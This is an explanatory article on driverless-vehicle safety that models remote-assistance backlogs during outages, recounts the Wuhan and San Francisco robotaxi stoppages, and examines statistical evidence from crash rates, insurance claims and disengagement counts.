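Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected everything remote staff proposed, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports an overloaded queue but does not show whether poor management made it worse. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When this happens, the order in which remote staff answer requests matters, because helping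 a car in the middle of a line achieves nothing until the car in front has moved.

### How a backlog grows

A queue of this kind can build up very quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road during a power cut, and each vehicle requests help after every 10 minutes of driving and stops until it gets an answer. The company has 20 remote staff, who each answer one request a minute.

At first all 1,000 vehicles are moving, so about 100 ask for help each minute and staff answer 20. The queue grows by 80 vehicles a minute. Vehicles that are already waiting ask no new questions, however, so the number of requests falls as more vehicles stop. The fleet settles when requests and answers are equal:

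moving vehicles ÷ 10 = 20, so 200 vehicles are moving

The other 800 vehicles are stopped. Staff release 20 of them a minute, so each stop lasts 800 ÷ 20 = 40 minutes. A vehicle then drives for 10 minutes and stops for another 40. The number still moving *t* minutes after the power cut is 200 + 800e^(−t/10). Half the fleet stops within about 10 minutes, which leaves the company very little time to notice the problem and respond.

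On a normal day, the same vehicles might each ask for help once every 100 minutes of driving. Staff would receive about 10 requests a minute and be idle half the time, and about 990 vehicles would be moving. Passengers would hardly notice if requests doubled, but any further increase would stop more of the fleet. Operators could therefore learn little about the effects of a surge from years of smooth service.

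Researchers who study teams of robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can keep working:

fan-out = (time working alone + time needed from a person) ÷ time needed from a person

In the example, this is (10 + 1) ÷ 1 = 11. Twenty staff can therefore support 220 vehicles, with 200 moving and 20 receiving help. The other 780 only lengthen the queue, so the company could take them off the road without reducing the number moving.

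In February 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty. If all the cars were on the road and each request took a minute of a worker's time, a queue would form once each car asked for help more often than about every 42 minutes. If requests took 15 seconds, each car could ask every 10 or 11 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to either limit because it, like the other six companies questioned by Senator Markey's office, refused to say how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo calls the raw number "not material" to understanding how well its cars drive. That is fair for ordinary driving, since cars often resolve their own questions, but predicting a backlog requires the request rate.

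The example overstates the disruption by assuming that every vehicle stops and waits, but it also ignores the delays vehicles cause by blocking each other. If blocked streets made vehicles request help after every 5 minutes of driving instead of every 10, only 100 would be moving and each stop would last 45 minutes.

### The Wuhan outage

Adding remote staff does not help a vehicle that cannot contact them. This may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped on main roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026).

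TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some robotaxis stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police recorded no injuries, but videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the cars.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours after his car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about half an hour he heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". He could have opened the door but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing the car. Another passenger reached a person within seconds by pressing the emergency button, then got out and walked away.

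Police made a preliminary finding that a system failure caused the stops, and this appears to be the only official explanation. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The unofficial explanations mostly agree that communication failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems, rather than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, states as fact that the cars stopped in place because they lost their connection to the cloud, but names no source. This explanation fits what passengers heard at the time. If it is right,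 the lost connection was a common-cause failure that both disabled the cars and cut off the help they needed.

The response was much stricter than in San Francisco. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April. Two weeks later, three national ministries ordered inspections of autonomous vehicle testing across the country (People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, 2026). At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits, so no company could enlarge its fleet or enter another city. Reuters could not verify this at the time (The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Some cities later resumed issuing permits after a safety review (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety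 review*).

By early August passengers could hail Apollo Go cars again in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily reports that the restart is limited mainly to suburban roads with lighter traffic. This limit reduces the harm if the cars stop again, but the restart does not show that Baidu has fixed the cause.

The most relevant change may be a draft mandatory standard for automated driving, completed in June. According to the 凤凰网 column, a vehicle will have to control itself safely using only its own systems if its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

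### San Francisco's floods in November 2026

Eleven months after the power cut, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco during heavy rain. The company had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an online registry of AI incidents.

At about 10:20 am on 18 November, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Julia Daniel, who filmed the scene, said the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

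Elsewhere in the city, Waymo passenger Edward Frazer had by then spent an hour and a half on a trip of a few miles from North Beach to Mission Bay. He said that his car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer reach support, which he guessed was receiving too many calls. Waymo suspended the service around 11 am.

Unlike the car in San Antonio that drove into a flood and prompted a recall, these cars stopped before the water. Flooding reached about three feet in one district that day, so stopping may have prevented something worse. But the cars then had no good way to proceed. A human driver facing a flooded lane would probably have turned round or followed the cars using the shallow lane.

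The accounts come from two frustrated members of the public and cover only a few cars, so they do not show how the fleet performed. They also do not show whether a shortage of remote staff caused the stops. Frazer could not reach passenger support, but that may be a different team from the one that assists cars remotely.

Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached, suspending its Bay Area service from 4 am on 23 November, before heavy rain and exceptionally high tides. The city was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel at the time (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

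### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be dangerous because of other vehicles or whatever made the car stop. Engineers often treat it as the safe response to uncertainty because a stationary car does little damage by itself. On an elevated expressway, however, drivers approach fast and have nowhere to swerve, and passengers cannot safely get out. On a narrow street, one stopped car can block an ambulance. In a flood or wildfire, the place where a car stops may quickly become more dangerous.

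How long a stop lasts also matters. In an invented example, suppose that crossing a dark junction without advice carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, that advice removes nearly all of that risk, and that each minute spent standing in the lane adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If an answer takes 30 seconds, asking is clearly worthwhile, because the wait adds only a twentieth of the risk that the advice removes. The two risks are equal at 10 minutes, and at 40 minutes waiting is four times as dangerous as crossing without advice.

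Asking the same question can therefore make a car safer on a quiet day but more dangerous during a backlog. The break-even time also depends on the location. If standing still were 100 times as risky on an expressway as at the junction, and moving off were as risky as crossing the junction, the break-even time would be six seconds.

Legal definitions do not settle how safe a stopping place must be. A car standing in a fast lane is "stable and stopped", as the European definition of a minimal risk condition requires, and its maker could argue that driving on blindly would have been riskier. Smith has argued for four years that the SAE definition should set a minimum standard for such stops.

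But moving can be more dangerous than stopping. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it. In 2023, a Cruise taxi pulled over after a collision while a woman was underneath it. Requiring cars to always clear the lane would make such accidents more likely unless the car could first confirm that no one was beneath or in front of it.

### Ways to prevent a fleet-wide stop

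The table roughly compares the remedies for the invented fleet. Each row changes only one thing in the example.

| Change | Vehicles moving | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 400 | 15 minutes |
| Half as many questions | 400 | 30 minutes |
| One answer releases five vehicles | About 910 | 1 minute |
| Only 220 vehicles on the road | 200 | 1 minute |
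| Vehicles decide alone after 5 minutes | About 670 | 5 minutes |

Hiring more staff is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. Avoiding a queue in the example would take 91 people, about 80 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Companies also cannot recruit staff during an emergency. Waymo's staff must pass a certification test for each type of request, and only a specialised American team handles the most complex requests. The company can move work between its four centres if one fails, but this would not help in a surge that exceeds the capacity of all four.

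After the power cut, Waymo decided to reduce its cars' requests for remote assistance. It began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but some of those requests may have been useful. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop without requesting help could drive against an officer's signal. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals shows that this was a real weakness.

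In the table, answers that apply to many cars at once help most. If 30 cars are waiting at the same dark junction, a remote worker could examine the junction once and advise all of them. A supervisor could also close a flooded street to the whole fleet or tell every car in a district to park. Smith suspects companies find fleet-level decisions difficult because they treat each car as independent. These decisions need careful checks, because one mistaken answer would send 30 cars through the junction instead of one.

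Letting vehicles decide alone after a time limit is the only remedy in the table that still works when the connection fails. In the example, though, staff would answer only 20 of the 67 requests a minute, so vehicles would make about 70 per cent of the decisions without the requested advice. That might be acceptable for crossing a quiet junction at walking pace, but it would be reckless for entering water of unknown depth. In that case, a vehicle that reaches the time limit should be allowed only to reverse, turn round or find a better place to stop. A manufacturer would have to set these limits in advance for each kind of place and request, then test them with the data link switched off.

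Taking vehicles off the road early compromises safety the least. In the table, it leaves as many vehicles moving as doing nothing, but almost none stuck. But the company has to act before the queue forms, because a car that is already stuck may need a person to fetch it. Storm forecasts made this possible on 23 November, but a substation fire happens without warning.

An emergency coordinator cannot suspend deliveries to a shelter the way Waymo suspended its taxi rides. The coordinator could still run only as many vans as the remote staff can support if all of them request help at once, and put a driver in any van whose route depends on a phone network that the storm might knock out.

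## Crash rates and disengagement counts

An emergency coordinator deciding whether to use a driverless van would want to know how often such vehicles hurt people. One measure is the crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Because serious crashes are rare, a fleet has to drive a very long way before its crash rate is good evidence of safety.

### How many miles are enough

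Suppose a vehicle causes deaths at a constant rate of *F* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without causing one is (1 − F)^n, or very nearly e^(−Fn). If that chance is only 5 per cent and the vehicle still completes the distance without a death, engineers can rule out a rate of *F* or higher with 95 per cent confidence. The distance needed is:

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ rate to be ruled out

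Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013:

−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety" calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026, so it could cover that distance in about 16 months.

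"95 per cent confidence" means that a vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have such a clean record only one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

The 275 million miles must also include no deaths. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and after two, about 578 million. Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers, rather than just as safe, takes far more miles. If its death rate were 20 per cent lower, a fleet would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence. At four million miles a week, that would take 53 years. The equivalent figure for injuries is 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

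The fatality rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994, the US had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which is higher than in 2013. An autonomous vehicle would need to drive only about 224 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the 2022 rate.

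The formula treats each mile as an independent trial with the same risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubt about this independence eventually undermines confidence in a vehicle, even one that never fails. The doubt is reasonable for a robotaxi fleet because its cars drive many of their miles on the same dry streets with the same software, and their failures can cluster, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026.

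### New software and earlier evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own. At Waymo's February pace, a company that updated its software monthly would collect about 17 million miles per version, far fewer than 275 million.

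Discarding everything learned from earlier versions seems wasteful, but according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the safety standards ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 do not specify how strongly earlier judgements should influence a safety claim after a change.

Engineers can calculate this with Bayesian methods. They start with a probability based on earlier evidence, such as simulations and design checks, and update it as the vehicle drives. But few engineers can justify an exact probability for every possible death rate. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires engineers to state only how confident they are that the vehicle has met its safety goal. It then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that answer.

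Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the least favourable case, the alternative is that the vehicle is just slightly worse than human drivers. Over 69 million miles, the safer vehicle has about a 99 per cent chance of causing no deaths, and the worse one has about a 47 per cent chance. Driving that distance without causing a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99 ÷ 47, or about 2.1, to 19 to 1. The engineers are then 95 per cent confident after a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If they start with only 10 per cent confidence, they need 476 million miles to reach the same level.

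The saving depends heavily on the engineers' initial belief. A vehicle no safer than human drivers would pass the 69-million-mile test almost half the time, so passing adds little support to that belief. A regulator would need to ask where the 90 per cent figure came from, especially if it was supplied by the company that wants to sell the vehicle.

A single death also increases the required distance much more under this method, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion using the formula from Zhao and colleagues. The least favourable assumption is now that the safer vehicle is almost perfect. Such a vehicle would hardly ever cause a death, so one death is strong evidence that the engineers were wrong.

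The method also applies to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need about 19 million, or roughly five weeks of driving for Waymo. If they are 80 per cent sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The number is higher because their belief that the new version is no worse than the old one is weaker than their earlier belief that the old one had met its safety goal. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a move to a new city.

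### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but not their death rate. Through June 2026, they drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any reported injury than the company would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas (about 183 instead of 1,024). They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

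| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

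Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the size of the reported improvement in each city depends largely on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in each area, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing the 1.9 figure with Waymo's rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

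Waymo then adjusts for location, because crashes are more common on busy streets. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 per cent of its driving there, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Waymo makes this adjustment with much smaller areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data gives only yearly averages.

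Waymo also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It uses a national estimate that 32 per cent go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74 per cent. The unreported share may differ between cities, but the adjustment cannot explain most of the gap. Waymo does not apply it to crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its vehicles also had 82 per cent fewer of those than human drivers.

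Random variation adds only modest uncertainty to the overall injury result. The 95 per cent range for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent, based on 183 crashes. For serious injuries, it is about 85 to 99 per cent, based on only three crashes. Both ranges treat the human benchmark as exact, so they exclude any error in it. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

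The average also combines every software version the company has used without a driver. Recent versions count for more because the fleet now drives more miles, but the average does not measure the safety of any single version. Waymo says that dividing the miles further would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release.

### Reporting rules and independent checks

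Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts because a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The order originally covered very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), so the total number of reports before and after that month is not directly comparable. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an inflated airbag.

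The order does not require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation financed by insurers, identifies this as a major gap in American safety monitoring in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

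IIHS made its own comparison using reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

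The main weakness of this method is that researchers must judge which crashes people would report. If they had counted 96 crashes instead of 64, the reduction would have been 52 per cent. Each judgement also takes time, and the full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo's injury analysis shows its largest improvement. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If San Franciscans seldom report minor crashes, the police data would make human drivers there look safer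 than they are.

Another weakness of the reports is that the companies write the descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify descriptions from all companies and compared its answers with separate fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in another field, 237 had descriptions that did not mention the police, and the model classed those crashes as unreportable. The IIHS researchers also relied on written descriptions, so they may have missed some reportable crashes.

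Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passengers on board, when there was nobody inside the car to injure. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. The same effect would make driverless delivery vans look safer, because they never carry passengers.

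Waymo acknowledges that its injury rate is lower partly because some of its cars are empty, but points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in crashes that inflate airbags is good evidence that most of the difference in injuries is not due to empty cars.

Streetsblog also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But even if careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs.

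Insurance claims provide a partial check with a higher standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison, but Waymo collaborated on it.

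Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 97 per cent fewer that involved no other road user. It had only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions, which made up almost half of its injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, so in most of these collisions another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Better software can prevent some of these collisions, for instance by braking less abruptly, but not all of them.

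### Disengagement counts

Before driverless fleets had enough miles for crash-rate comparisons, people often judged companies by their disengagements. A disengagement happens when control passes from the driving software to a safety driver, whether the software or the driver initiates it. California required companies that tested cars with safety drivers to report these events every year.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 study by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, analysed companies' reports covering September 2014 to November 2016, when 144 vehicles drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers used software to search the companies' notes for phrases that indicated a cause, and traced 64 per cent of disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceived the road and made driving decisions. Other causes included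 frozen software and computer errors.

These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted short notes. For example, they classed Waymo's phrase "disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" as a machine-learning or design problem, although it describes another road user's behaviour. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz contributed almost two-thirds of the disengagements but only 0.4 per cent of the miles, so the percentages reflect those two companies' early prototypes more than Waymo's cars, which drove 95 per cent of the miles.

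| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 |

The companies were measuring different things, so the last column is not a reliable ranking. Each used its own report format. Bosch and GM Cruise described all their disengagements as planned tests, although Banerjee and colleagues believed that only the tests were planned and the disengagements happened naturally. Some companies tested on motorways and others on crowded city streets. A cautious safety driver who takes over whenever a cyclist comes near will also record more disengagements than one who waits, even in the same car.

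A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads or by telling its drivers to intervene less, but intervening less would make testing more dangerous. In Uber's fatal Tempe crash, the safety driver took over too late, so a disengagement count would have recorded nothing during the five seconds when the software was failing.

The accident figures in the 2018 study have similar problems. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that the test cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. The range is wide partly because some companies had driven very few miles. The companies also had to report any contact that caused damage, while human drivers leave many small collisions unreported.

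Zhao and colleagues consider falling disengagement rates useful for planning tests but unsuitable as proof of safety. Most disengagements would not have led to a crash, so a company can eliminate hundreds of harmless ones without fixing the rare fault that could kill someone. Driverless taxis have no safety driver, so they have no disengagements of this kind. The nearest equivalent is their rate of remote assistance requests, which companies refuse to publish.

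### How an average hides a flood

A fleet's crash rate is an average over the conditions in which it drives, and nearly all of those are ordinary. Suppose 1 mile in 100,000 is on a flooded road, and the risk of injury there is 1,000 times the normal risk. The overall rate, as a multiple of normal, is:

0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 1,000 = 1.01

The overall rate rises by only 1 per cent. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, the fleet would have driven about 2,700 miles on flooded roads and had about two injury crashes there. Nobody could detect two additional crashes in a total of 183, which could easily vary by 25 in either direction by chance.

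If an emergency coordinator's relief van drove half its miles on flooded roads, the same risk would raise its overall injury rate to about 500 times normal. Even if the van and the robotaxi had identical software, the robotaxi's excellent average would be almost useless for predicting the van's injury rate.

Counting flooded miles separately would help, but they accumulate slowly. A fleet would need to drive about 45,000 flooded miles without an injury to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the injury rate on flooded roads is less than 100 times Waymo's normal rate. If 1 mile in 100,000 is flooded, the fleet would have to drive 4.5 billion miles in total, which would take more than 20 years at four million miles a week.

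Real fleets may provide even less evidence about disasters than this calculation suggests, because companies suspend service when a severe storm approaches. The robotaxis' average crash rate therefore excludes the most dangerous conditions, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through the storm. Analysts have similarly criticized Waymo's results for coming only from city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

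### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can cause serious harm without hitting anything. Waymo's crash rate does not include the robotaxi that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during San Francisco's power cut, or the one that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such events rarely appear in the data companies must report, according to a Verge article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). The federal order requires a company to report a collision if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, but a blocked road involves no collision.

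Waymo's crash rate also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If another driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo may have to report the crash, but its comparison with human drivers doesn't count it. Police data on human drivers leaves out such crashes too, so the comparison is consistent in this respect. But if robotaxis create a hazard more often than people do, such as by stopping in a live lane, the comparison would miss the resulting crashes when nothing touches the robotaxi.

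Crash rates also omit near misses. Waymo's recalls for floods and closed freeway lanes covered many events in which nobody was hurt, and the injury comparison excludes freeways. Other events go unreported because the company does not know about them, as may have happened with some of Tesla's low-visibility crashes.

A more useful record for emergency work would count how often vehicles entered floodwater, blocked a rescue route or stopped and could not continue, and divide each count by the number of times they faced that situation. It would also need to include failed deliveries, because a fleet that stays in its depot throughout a flood has no crashes.
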